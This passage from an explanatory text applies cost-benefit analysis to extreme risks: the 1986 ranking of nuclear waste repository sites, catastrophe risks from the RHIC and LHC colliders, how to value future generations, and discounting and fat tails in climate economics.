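The second line converts millions of dollars into a scale from 0 to 100, on which $200 million is worth one point. At Richton Dome, for example, the specialists expected traffic accidents involving waste shipments to kill 5.3 members of the public, which adds $21.2 million. They put local disruption at level 2, which the managers considered a fifth as bad as the worst level, so it adds $100 million. Adding the harms is valid only if the badness of each one doesn't depend on the levels of the others. The analysts checked in the interviews that the managers saw it that way.

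| Site | Expected deaths before closure | Health and safety ($ million) | Environment and local disruption ($ million) | Costs ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 40 | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 | 75.7 |
| Richton Dome | 39 | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 | 70.1 |
| Deaf Smith | 43 | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 | 66.9 |
| Davis Canyon | 44 | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 | 61.3 |
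| Hanford | 72 | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 | 48.5 |

Costs determined this order because they differ by up to $5.45 billion between sites, while all other harms together differ by at most $158 million. The Department explained that earlier screening had removed sites that did badly on safety or the environment but had not considered cost. Most of the expected deaths come from mining and traffic accidents rather than radiation.

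The sites hardly differed in the period after closure. The specialists estimated that even Hanford, the worst site, would release only 0.2 percent of what federal rules allowed over 10,000 years. Under EPA's assumptions, releases at the full limit would cause about 700 cancer deaths in that time, so Hanford's would cause between one and two. All five sites scored above 99.7 out of 100 for this period. The analysts took a weighted average of the scores for the two periods, and the sites ranked in the same order for almost any choice of weights.

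### What could change the ranking

The ranking depended very little on the managers' values. Multiplying the value of every death by 25 left the order unchanged. On the Department's figures, Richton Dome would overtake Yucca Mountain only if deaths were valued at about 60 times the managers' values, or roughly $60 million per worker and $250 million per member of the public. The analysts also doubled the value of local disruption and tried different attitudes to risk, but neither changed the order.

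Errors in the cost estimates could change the ranking of the sites. The Department thought each repository might cost 35 percent more or less than estimated. If only Hanford cost 35 percent less, it would move from last place to second. The Department considered this very unlikely, because whatever lowered the cost of one repository would probably lower the cost of the others too.

Yucca Mountain's lead also depended on how well it would contain the waste. Under pessimistic assumptions, in which unexpected features in the rock let much more material escape, Yucca Mountain loses first place once a cancer death after closure counts as much as one before it, and drops out of the top three if the later death counts about twice as much. The Department called its ranking stable except under "the most extreme assumptions" about both performance and weights. Although the pessimistic assumptions about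 performance are extreme, giving deaths before and after closure equal weight is not. The Department's own siting guidelines gave safety after closure more importance than anything before it.

### The Academy's review

The Board that had condemned the 1984 comparison reviewed the new one and, in April 1986, called its method "state of the art" and appropriate for the purpose. It correctly predicted, from one site's results for the period before closure, that costs would largely determine the ranking. It concluded that the method was more useful for showing what the decision depended on than for making the decision.

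This endorsement was limited. Unlike the reviewers of the arsenic rule, the Board left the numbers largely unexamined. It did not check the data, the scores or the trade-offs, and at its own request it did not see the final ranking. It was disappointed that the Department had twice ignored its advice to bring independent experts into the scoring, and it suggested that the Department could also have sought value judgments from outside. The Board saw no sign of bias but warned that relying entirely on insiders could raise suspicions of it.

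### The sites the Department chose

The Radioactive Exchange's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) reports that Energy Secretary John Herrington announced the choice of Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford on May 28, with the president's approval. The analysis had ranked Yucca Mountain first, Deaf Smith third and Hanford last. The Department had proposed the same three sites in 1984, before it did the analysis.

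The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gives the reasons. The siting guidelines placed cost among the least important considerations, and the cost estimates were still preliminary. When costs were excluded, Hanford did best of all the sites on the remaining measures for the period before closure. The law also required the Department to study different types of rock where practicable, so that a flaw common to one type would not eliminate every site.

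The Department's argument about costs is weak. The managers had already set the value of costs somewhat low to comply with the guidelines, so the Department was reducing the weight on costs a second time. For Hanford to reach the top three on the Department's figures, a dollar of cost would have to count for less than 1.4 cents. The Department also noted in its recommendation that discounting would sharply reduce the costs, especially Hanford's, but the analysts had decided against discounting because they thought it would add no insight. Discounting couldn't have put Hanford in the top three anyway. Waste shipments were due to begin in 1998, so much of the construction had to come before then, and even at 7 percent a dollar due in twelve years is worth 44 cents.

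Diversity is a much better reason, because the Department was choosing three sites to study rather than one to build on. Suppose each site has a 30 percent chance of proving unsuitable, and that the salt sites would all fail together. Studying the three top-ranked sites, two of which are salt, leaves a 9 percent chance of finding no usable site. Replacing one of the salt sites with Hanford cuts this to 2.7 percent. Hanford's high cost then matters less, since the government would need to build there only if the other sites failed.

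But Deaf Smith and Richton Dome are both salt sites, so diversity can't explain why the Department preferred Deaf Smith. Deaf Smith was better by the equivalent of $10 million before counting costs, but a repository there would cost $650 million more. The Department also observed that Deaf Smith ranked in the top three under most combinations of measures. Counting top-three rankings ignores the size of the differences between sites, which the analysts had worked hard to measure.

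The foreword to the analysis said a separate report would examine combinations of three sites. The recommendation discusses diversity in a few paragraphs but doesn't estimate the value of any combination. So the Department had to choose a combination of three sites with a detailed formal analysis only of which single site was best.

Keeney addressed that question in a separate 1987 article and concluded that studying sites one after another would be much cheaper than studying three at once. For example, if each site costs $1 billion to study, studying three together costs $3 billion. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of failing, and the government studies the next site only after the previous one fails, the average cost is $1.39 billion. However, each failure would cause a delay, and the government would lose the chance to compare fully studied sites. The Department could not simply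 adopt this plan, because the law required it to recommend three sites.

Publishing the analysis let anyone with the two documents compare the ranking with the choice, work out what the Department had to believe about costs to justify it, and find that its reasons supported choosing Hanford much better than Deaf Smith. In 1984, outsiders could only have complained about the scoring. But the analysis did not bind the secretary, and it shouldn't have, since it left out diversity. It is less clear whether it influenced him at all. The same three sites may have been the best choice both times, or the Department may have made up its mind before the analysts began.

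### Whose trade-offs

Critics of this kind of analysis object that managers in Washington can't decide how much harm a repository does to people in Nevada or Texas. Keeney's earlier *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* partly supports them, since it recognized that environmental decisions usually involve several groups with very different preferences, all of which matter. A single utility function can't represent such groups unless someone first decides how much weight each should get. The Department avoided that problem by asking only its own managers.

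Asking residents for their trade-offs would probably not have changed the ranking. For Hanford to displace one of the top three, the values for environmental damage and local disruption would have to be about 38 times as high. The worst level of local disruption would then count as $19 billion, more than the cost of any of the repositories. Residents might well have put that value on disruption to their own town, but if every town had done so, the analysts would still have had to choose among the towns.

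The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of measures. The worst level on the scale for historical and religious places was serious damage that no one could adequately repair to four places of major significance, such as an Indian burial ground, to use one of the Department's examples. The managers valued this damage at $20 million, about 0.2 percent of the cost of a typical repository. Many people whose ancestors are buried there would reject any price. None of the fourteen measures covered whether a state or tribe agreed to take the waste. This omission matters because a repository imposes a risk on its neighbors for the benefit of electricity users elsewhere.

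In December 1987 Congress amended the act and directed the Department to study only Yucca Mountain, the site the analysis had ranked first. Congress had good reason to avoid the cost of studying the other two sites. But Nevada also had far fewer votes in Congress than Texas, and it is hard to know how much the ranking contributed to the decision. Nevada's government fought the project for decades.

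The change also ended the study of alternative sites, so the Department of Energy could no longer compare sites to find the best one. Its *General Guidelines for the Recommendation of Sites for Nuclear Waste Repositories*, a later proposal to revise the siting rules, concentrates on how to judge whether Yucca Mountain is suitable.

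## Particle colliders and very small chances of catastrophe

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision could destroy the Earth, and the laboratory had to consider that possibility. The fear returned before CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, started its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008.

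People worried about three possible disasters. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might shift empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Or it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

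*The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that the physicist Frank Wilczek drew a lot of press interest by writing that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible." Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a safety report.

### Evidence from the Moon

Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They listed four conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) must last long enough to do harm, their stable form must be negatively charged, and the collisions must be able to make one. They thought each condition unlikely. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. One model put the chance of producing a typical dangerous strangelet in RHIC's ten planned years at about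 2 in 10³⁵.

They also looked for evidence that depended less on such models. Cosmic rays are fast nuclei from space. They have hit the Moon for about 5 billion years, with no atmosphere to stop them. In that time, iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

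Cosmic rays striking the Moon are an imperfect comparison for collisions in a collider. A cosmic ray hits the Moon from one side, so any strangelet it made would move fast and probably break up in the soil, whereas two beams that meet head-on in a collider could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Nuclei as heavy as gold are also rare in cosmic rays. The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz avoided the speed problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. They reasoned that if these collisions made dangerous strangelets, stars would sweep them up and explode, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do.

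The limits below are for ten years of operation, and the expected deaths are for the 6 billion people alive in 2000.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
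| Moon, gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy | none | none |
| Supernovae | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

Jaffe and colleagues took the first limit most seriously, because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies. They admitted that no limit based on observation alone was fully satisfactory. Even the supernova limit fails if a strangelet lasts long enough to do harm on Earth but decays before a star can absorb it.

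In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy had hit the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programs. A fast black hole made this way could pass straight through the Earth if it had no electric charge, so they also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop one. Black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed these stars, yet astronomers can still see them. The report gives no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), co-author Michelangelo Mangano of the LHC report spoke of chances below 10⁻⁴⁰.

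Four of the five members of the LHC group worked at CERN. CERN (2008) reports that five outside scientists examined the group's work in detail and that its full Scientific Policy Committee, with 20 outside members, endorsed the findings unanimously. The five outside scientists, named in *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* by Braun-Munzinger, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues, were all physicists. Few other people could have checked the calculations, but physicists as a group had an interest in seeing the machines run. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that CERN could have gained from a delay at RHIC, but a group of physicists at CERN still found RHIC safe. This is only mildly reassuring, because CERN was planning heavy-ion collisions of its own.

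### How small is small enough

A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to eight expected deaths. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, that is an expected loss of $80 million. An analysis should count this loss, though it is too small to rule out a major experiment.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) applied this reasoning to RHIC by multiplying the published limits on the chance of catastrophe by the world's population. The supernova limit, which Dar and his colleagues had called safe and stringent, allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought nobody would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, for instance through radiation. For anyone averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected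 number of people.

Kent emphasized that these figures are upper limits and that the true risk may be zero. But someone who relies on a limit alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the limit.

The physicists had also misread their own numbers. Dar and his colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their upper limit on the risk, one in 50 million per decade, does not rule out even near-certain disaster over that time. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that a limit of roughly one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent objected, Jaffe and colleagues removed such remarks and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorized RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new authorization.

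He then compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly chance of accidents that might kill about five people below one in a million. For extinction to cause no more expected deaths per year than this, its yearly chance must be no more than about one in 10¹⁵. Even the strictest limit from the Moon is about 2,000 times higher.

Like any fixed ceiling, this one does not account for the experiment's value, as Kent partly conceded. His example of 120 certain deaths is more convincing, because people who reject that trade already know the experiment has benefits. Laboratory officials had discussed a looser ceiling, the "asteroid test," which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an existing risk does not justify adding an avoidable one.

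Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to RHIC in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. The Harvard Crimson reports that his reasoning led to 600 expected deaths over a decade, which implies a one in 10 million chance of disaster. At his starting VSL of $7 million per death, the expected loss is $4.2 billion. The Harvard physicists the newspaper consulted all rejected his calculation. One in 10 million lies between the published limits, but those limits are not estimates of the risk, and nobody had evidence that it was anywhere near that high. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) agreed that such dangers deserve more attention but found Posner's framework thin and unevenly applied.

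Posner could have calculated a break-even probability instead. Suppose RHIC's discoveries were worth $1 billion more than it cost. If a disaster would kill 6 billion people and each life is valued at $7 million, the loss would be $42 quadrillion, so running RHIC is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below one in 42 million. The supernova limit of one in 50 million only just meets this test, while the theoretical estimate of 2 in 10³⁵ meets it easily. The decision depends almost entirely on how far to trust the theory.

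Brookhaven also had options between starting at once and never starting. Kent suggested more theoretical work and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments. At the LHC, Ellis and colleagues expected a thousand heavy-ion collisions to be enough for a first test of the model behind their strangelet argument. Stopping to check after them would have little downside, and those collisions would expose the world to only a tiny fraction of any risk from the full program.

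### Errors in the safety argument

Physicists normally ignore an idea that has a 1 percent chance of being right. Kent's earlier *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* warned that this habit is unsafe when the Earth is at stake, because even a one in a million chance of error is then "far from negligible."

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this concern into a formula. When a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

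P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in 100,000 if it is flawed. The first term is just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/100,000, or ten in a billion. The total is about 11 in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. This raises the expected deaths from eight to 88.

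| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 in a billion | about 8,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 in a billion | 88 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 16 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.01 in a billion | 8 |

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. If the estimated risk is 10 percent, a one in 1,000 chance of error can't change the figure much. Doubts about an argument could in principle raise or lower an estimate, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher.

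There is good evidence that careful arguments fail more often than once in a billion. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and a statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. Physicists have also made serious errors in dangerous experiments. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers overlooked the contribution of lithium-7. The supernova argument for RHIC's safety has around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each gives a 0.3 percent chance that at least one is wrong.

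In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if most planets were destroyed, any observers would be living on one that survived. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

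Their limit was lower than the supernova limit they had set out to correct, which shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Retractions and dosing errors help to estimate P(not A), the chance that an argument is flawed, but they hardly help to estimate P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if it is. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea of this second number, but they call it overly bold to put it below 0.15 percent for the LHC without a substantial argument.

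That goes too far, because discarding one argument leaves everything else physicists know. If each of the four conditions for a strangelet disaster had an independent one in ten chance of being true, the chance of disaster would be one in 10,000. If each had a one in 100 chance, it would be one in 100 million. If an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, allowing for the flaw raises that estimate about a hundredfold in the first case and by 1 percent in the second. But the conditions may not be independent, since one mistake about strange matter could affect several of them.

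The formula shows where more checking would help, even though it can't produce a reliable estimate of the risk. Suppose a second review has a 50 percent chance of finding any flaw, and that the laboratory would not run the machine if it found one. In the example with 88 expected deaths, 80 come from a flawed argument, and the review would prevent 40 of them. At $10 million per death, that is worth $400 million, far more than a review costs. If the chance of disaster under a flawed argument were only one in 100 million, the review would still be worth about $400,000, enough to pay a few physicists to look for mistakes.

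A second, independent argument would also help. The LHC physicists had three reasons to dismiss the danger from black holes: they should evaporate, any that didn't should be unable to stay electrically neutral, and dense stars have survived them. If each argument had an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But the arguments share some of their physics, so the real chance is probably higher.

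### The value of the future

The calculations so far count only people alive now. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed the further losses from extinction in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. People can rebuild after a war or a depression, but extinction leaves nobody to recover, so the loss includes all the welfare that would have followed.

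Ethical views differ on whether to count that loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist suffer no harm. On the total view, the absence of their worthwhile lives is itself a loss. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value, though he accepts that the total view also has problems.

Kent roughly estimated how many lives are at stake. If 10 billion people live at any one time, each for 100 years, then 100 million new lives begin every year. Over the billion years for which the Earth may remain habitable, that comes to 10¹⁷ lives. Counting them would tighten his limit from one in 10¹⁵ to one in 10²² a year.

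The result depends very heavily on how one treats the distant future. In the table, Kent's figure of 100 million new lives a year stays fixed while the other assumptions vary.

| Treatment of future lives | Future lives lost | Expected loss at a one in a billion chance |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted at 5 percent a year | 2 billion | 2 |
| Discounted at 1 percent a year | 10 billion | 10 |
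| Not discounted, with a one in six chance of extinction each century | 55 billion | 55 |
| Not discounted, with survival for a billion years | 10¹⁷ | 100 million |

Leigh objects to discounting lives as if they were income. At 5 percent, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years, which few people would accept. But refusing to discount isn't enough to produce the enormous figure in the last row. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or a comparable catastrophe in the coming century at one in six. If the chance of extinction stayed that high, humanity would last only about 550 more years on average, so preventing one disaster would save far fewer future lives than that figure implies. The largest figures therefore depend on assuming that the chance of extinction from other causes is low.

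A government can take extinction seriously without settling these questions. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a one in a million chance of extinction is worth $80 billion to the people now alive. Leigh cites similar results for AI, including an economic model that supports large spending on safety even when it places no value on future generations. Under such a policy, citizens pay only for their own safety, which makes it easier to defend in public than a policy based on 10¹⁷ people who may never exist.

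### When tiny chances dominate

With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, even a one in 10¹⁵ chance of extinction amounts to 100 expected deaths. A laboratory that accepted this reasoning might spend its whole safety budget on remote, speculative risks and nothing on fire exits. Philosophers call an extreme version of the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill 10³⁰ people by magic if you refuse. Even if you think he has only a one in 10²⁰ chance of being able to do it, the expected loss is 10 billion lives. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) states the objection that a principle that takes tiny probabilities seriously could prohibit almost anything if someone claims a big enough disaster.

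Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but nobody can prove that holding on to it won't either. Since there is no known mechanism in either case, the two chances cancel out. This argument works for the pencil but not for strangelets, because physicists had described a specific way a collision could cause a disaster and knew of no comparable way an idle collider could.

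The calculation should also include tiny chances of enormous benefits. Kent acknowledges that research at RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves a vast number of future lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with one in 10¹⁵. If so, counting future generations could favor running the collider. The answer then depends on whether such a discovery is more likely than a catastrophe, and nobody can estimate either of these tiny probabilities.

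A society that faces several threats can also spend less on any one of them. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) notes that choosing which of several catastrophes to avert is not straightforward. If each of five threats, taken alone, justified spending 30 percent of national income, no country could pay to avert them all.

A simpler rule is to ignore every chance below some threshold, such as one in a billion. But the result depends on how one divides the risks. If a thousand laboratories each run an experiment with a one in 2 billion chance of killing everyone, each can ignore its own risk, while together they create a one in 2 million chance, or 4,000 expected deaths. A threshold is safer if it applies to the whole program of experiments, though someone still has to decide which experiments count as one program.

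Another solution is to cap how bad any outcome can count as being. If no loss counts for more than a trillion lives, the mugger's threat amounts to an expected loss of a hundred-millionth of a life, too little to justify handing over your wallet. A one in a billion chance of losing 10¹⁷ future lives still counts as 1,000 expected deaths, so a laboratory would have to take the risk seriously, but the risk would not override everything else. However, above the cap, killing a thousand times as many people counts as no worse, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks every life matters equally.

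## Climate policy with extreme outcomes and disputed probabilities

Economists have applied cost-benefit analysis to climate change more often than to any other possible global catastrophe. In the standard analysis, governments should cut emissions until avoiding one more ton costs as much as the damage that ton would do. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built the best-known model, recalled in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that early analyses mostly called for modest cuts at first and much stricter ones in later decades.

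In October 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern's review for the British government called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that this advice depended on a discount rate near zero and would not hold under a more ordinary one.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the Ramsey formula

The usual formula for the discount rate comes from work on saving by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

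discount rate = δ + e × g

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The exponent e is the one in OMB's income weights, but here it compares generations instead of households. If people in 2100 are richer, a dollar of damage will hurt them less than it would hurt people now.

Stern's discount rate was 1.4 percent, according to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019). The table begins with his inputs and changes them one at a time until the rate reaches 5 percent, which is closer to the return on private investment. Nordhaus's 2008 model used the δ and e values in the last two rows.

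| δ | e | g | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 1.75% | 5.0% | $7,600 |

A measure that prevents this damage for $100,000 passes easily at Stern's rate and fails badly at 5 percent, even if everyone agrees on the climate science.

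Stern thought that people born later have just as strong a claim to a good life. He set δ at 0.1 percent only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. Nordhaus chose δ and e so that the formula would match market returns. If other investments earn 5 percent a year, $7,600 invested today will pay for $1 million of damage in a century. Anyone who spends more than that to prevent the damage leaves future people poorer than they could have been. This is a good argument if someone actually invests the money and leaves it alone for a hundred years. Otherwise the future victims get nothing, as happens when the compensation in the Kaldor-Hicks test is never paid.

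Market returns are also a doubtful guide to what society should want. *Discounting Nordhaus* uses classical growth theory to argue that inferring society's preferences from the return on capital means adopting the preferences of capital owners.

The Cato Institute's *nordhaus vs stern* quotes Nordhaus's best counterexample to Stern, a "wrinkle" in the climate that destroys 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 on. By Stern's test, removing it would be worth a single payment today of 15 percent of world consumption, or about $7 trillion. The payment is so large because the damage grows with the economy. Growth therefore cancels out of the calculation and only δ discounts future losses, so losing a given share of output in the year 3000 counts for more than a third as much as losing it now.

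Most of the absurdity in the example comes from the low e rather than the low δ. At 1.3 percent growth, people in 2200 will be about twelve times as rich as people were in 2006, and it is unreasonable to ask a poor generation to give up 15 percent of its consumption to spare a rich one such a small loss. Raising e from 1 to 2 while keeping δ at 0.1 percent cuts the justified payment more than a hundredfold. However, someone who uses a high e to discount damage to rich descendants should also support large transfers from rich to poor people today, for the same reason. With OMB's e of 1.4 and Stern's other inputs, the discount rate is 1.9 percent and the $1 million of damage has a present value of about $149,000.

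The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman was also skeptical of Stern's low rate, but argued in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) that economists were much less sure of the right rate than they admitted. This uncertainty favors lower rates. If 1.4 percent and 5 percent are equally likely to be right, the expected value of the damage is halfway between $249,000 and $7,600, or about $128,000. A single rate of 2.1 percent gives the same result, well below the 3.2 percent average of the two rates. Averaging the values makes sense if the doubt is about future returns on investment, but less sense if it is about what people owe their descendants.

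### The dismal theorem

Uncertainty about growth raises the value of protecting the future, because an extra dollar is worth most in the futures where people are poor. With e at 2, it is worth 100 times as much to someone left with a tenth of today's consumption as to someone who has all of it, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with a hundredth. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with spread s. Compared with a future in which growth is certain, a guaranteed extra dollar is then worth more by a factor of

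exp(e²s²/2)

If e is 2, this is only 1.02 when s is 0.1, but 7.4 when s is 1 and almost 3,000 when s is 2.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman asked what follows if nobody knows s. Analysts have to infer it from a limited number of observations, and few of those bear on catastrophes because catastrophes are rare, so some chance remains that s is very large. In Weitzman's model, this chance shrinks as a power of s. If the power is ten, each doubling of s makes the chance about a thousand times smaller. Averaging over all possible values of s gives the distribution a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

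The value of the extra dollar eventually rises much faster than the probability falls. Going from a spread of 1 to a spread of 2 multiplies the value by about 400, which doesn't make up for the thousandfold drop in probability. But going from 2 to 4 multiplies it by 26 billion, while the probability again drops about a thousandfold. The difference grows with each later doubling, so the expected value of the extra dollar is infinite. The expected loss of utility is also infinite if e is above 1. More observations don't change this, because they only raise the power from ten to twenty or a hundred, and an exponential eventually overtakes any power. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce warming slightly.

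To show that the tail mattered in practice, Weitzman roughly estimated how much the Earth would eventually warm if greenhouse gases doubled. He averaged 22 studies and got a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C. He then accounted for the gases that warming would release from thawing soils. In a simple model, warming is 1.2/(1 − f) degrees, where f is the strength of the feedbacks, so 7°C means f is 0.83. Adding 0.067 to f for the thawing soils gives 11.5°C. He rounded this to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and put the chance of more than 20°C at 1 percent, over roughly two centuries. He called these figures "unbelievably crude."

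Weitzman's figures now look too high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, put the very likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2 to 5°C. If 5°C replaces 7°C as the level with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded, Weitzman's method gives about 7°C with thawing soils included. That would still be disastrous, but better evidence has lowered the estimated probability of extreme warming.

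### The floor under consumption

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally either. He assumed that consumption cannot fall below some very low level, and calculated that level from a number he called λ. It resembles the VSL, but measures what society would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilization, in multiples of yearly consumption. With e at 2, the lowest possible consumption is 1/(1 + λ) of today's, and the largest share of consumption worth paying to remove a probability q of catastrophe is

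qλ / (1 + qλ)

| λ | Lowest consumption, as a share of today's | Worth paying to remove a 1 in 200 chance | Worth paying to remove a 1 in 20,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 33% |

Ordinary estimates of the VSL are roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. Weitzman thought the figure for civilization should be much higher, but wage studies and surveys can't measure how much higher. The floor therefore makes the answer finite but no easier to find. Depending on the figure used, a government facing a 1 in 20,000 chance of collapse should spend half a percent of its income or a third of it.

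### Three replies

Nordhaus objected to several parts of the argument, beginning with the assumption that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. If that were true, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10²⁰. No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why any should.

Nordhaus also tried to show that warming has a limit. An Antarctic ice core shows that temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over the last 400,000 years. Each drives the other, so the raw relationship exaggerates the effect of carbon dioxide and can serve as an upper bound. That bound is about 11°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and he suggested ruling out anything above 12°C. But a limit on warming doesn't limit the loss, as Weitzman had already observed, because nobody knows what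 12°C of warming would do to people.

Nordhaus then looked at how often economies collapse. The theorem holds in a simple version of the model only if e is greater than k + 1, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. In data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per person fell by more than half in 1.1 percent of the overlapping ten-year periods. He estimated k at about 4.2 for all large declines and 2.4 for the very worst. With k at 3, e would have to exceed 4, which is higher than most economists think plausible. This evidence is more useful for wars and revolutions than for climate. The worst declines matter most and have the fattest tail, and a country that collapses while its neighbors prosper can trade with them and receive aid, which would not be possible if the whole world collapsed.

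Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted for the sake of argument that the tail might be fat and disputed only that an extra dollar would be infinitely valuable. He compared two distributions for warming by 2100, one thin-tailed and one fat-tailed, each with about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C was 0.7 percent with the thin tail and 4.1 percent with the fat one. He assumed that T degrees of warming would reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level, and that an extra dollar stops becoming more valuable once consumption falls below some level.

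The table follows his formulas with e at 2. An extra dollar without warming has a value of 1.

| Consumption at which an extra dollar stops gaining value, as a share of today's | Expected value with the thin tail | Expected value with the fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| never | 13.0 | infinite |

In the first row, the thin tail makes cutting emissions more valuable than the fat tail does, because it has more probability at moderately bad temperatures. Pindyck's conclusion that the debate over fat and thin tails was misplaced holds for the limits he considered most closely, such as a 90 percent loss of consumption. But the fat tail matters enormously with Weitzman's limits of 1 percent and 0.1 percent of present consumption. The rows for those two limits are only illustrative, since Pindyck's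 formula doesn't reduce consumption to 1 percent until warming reaches an unrealistic 99°C.

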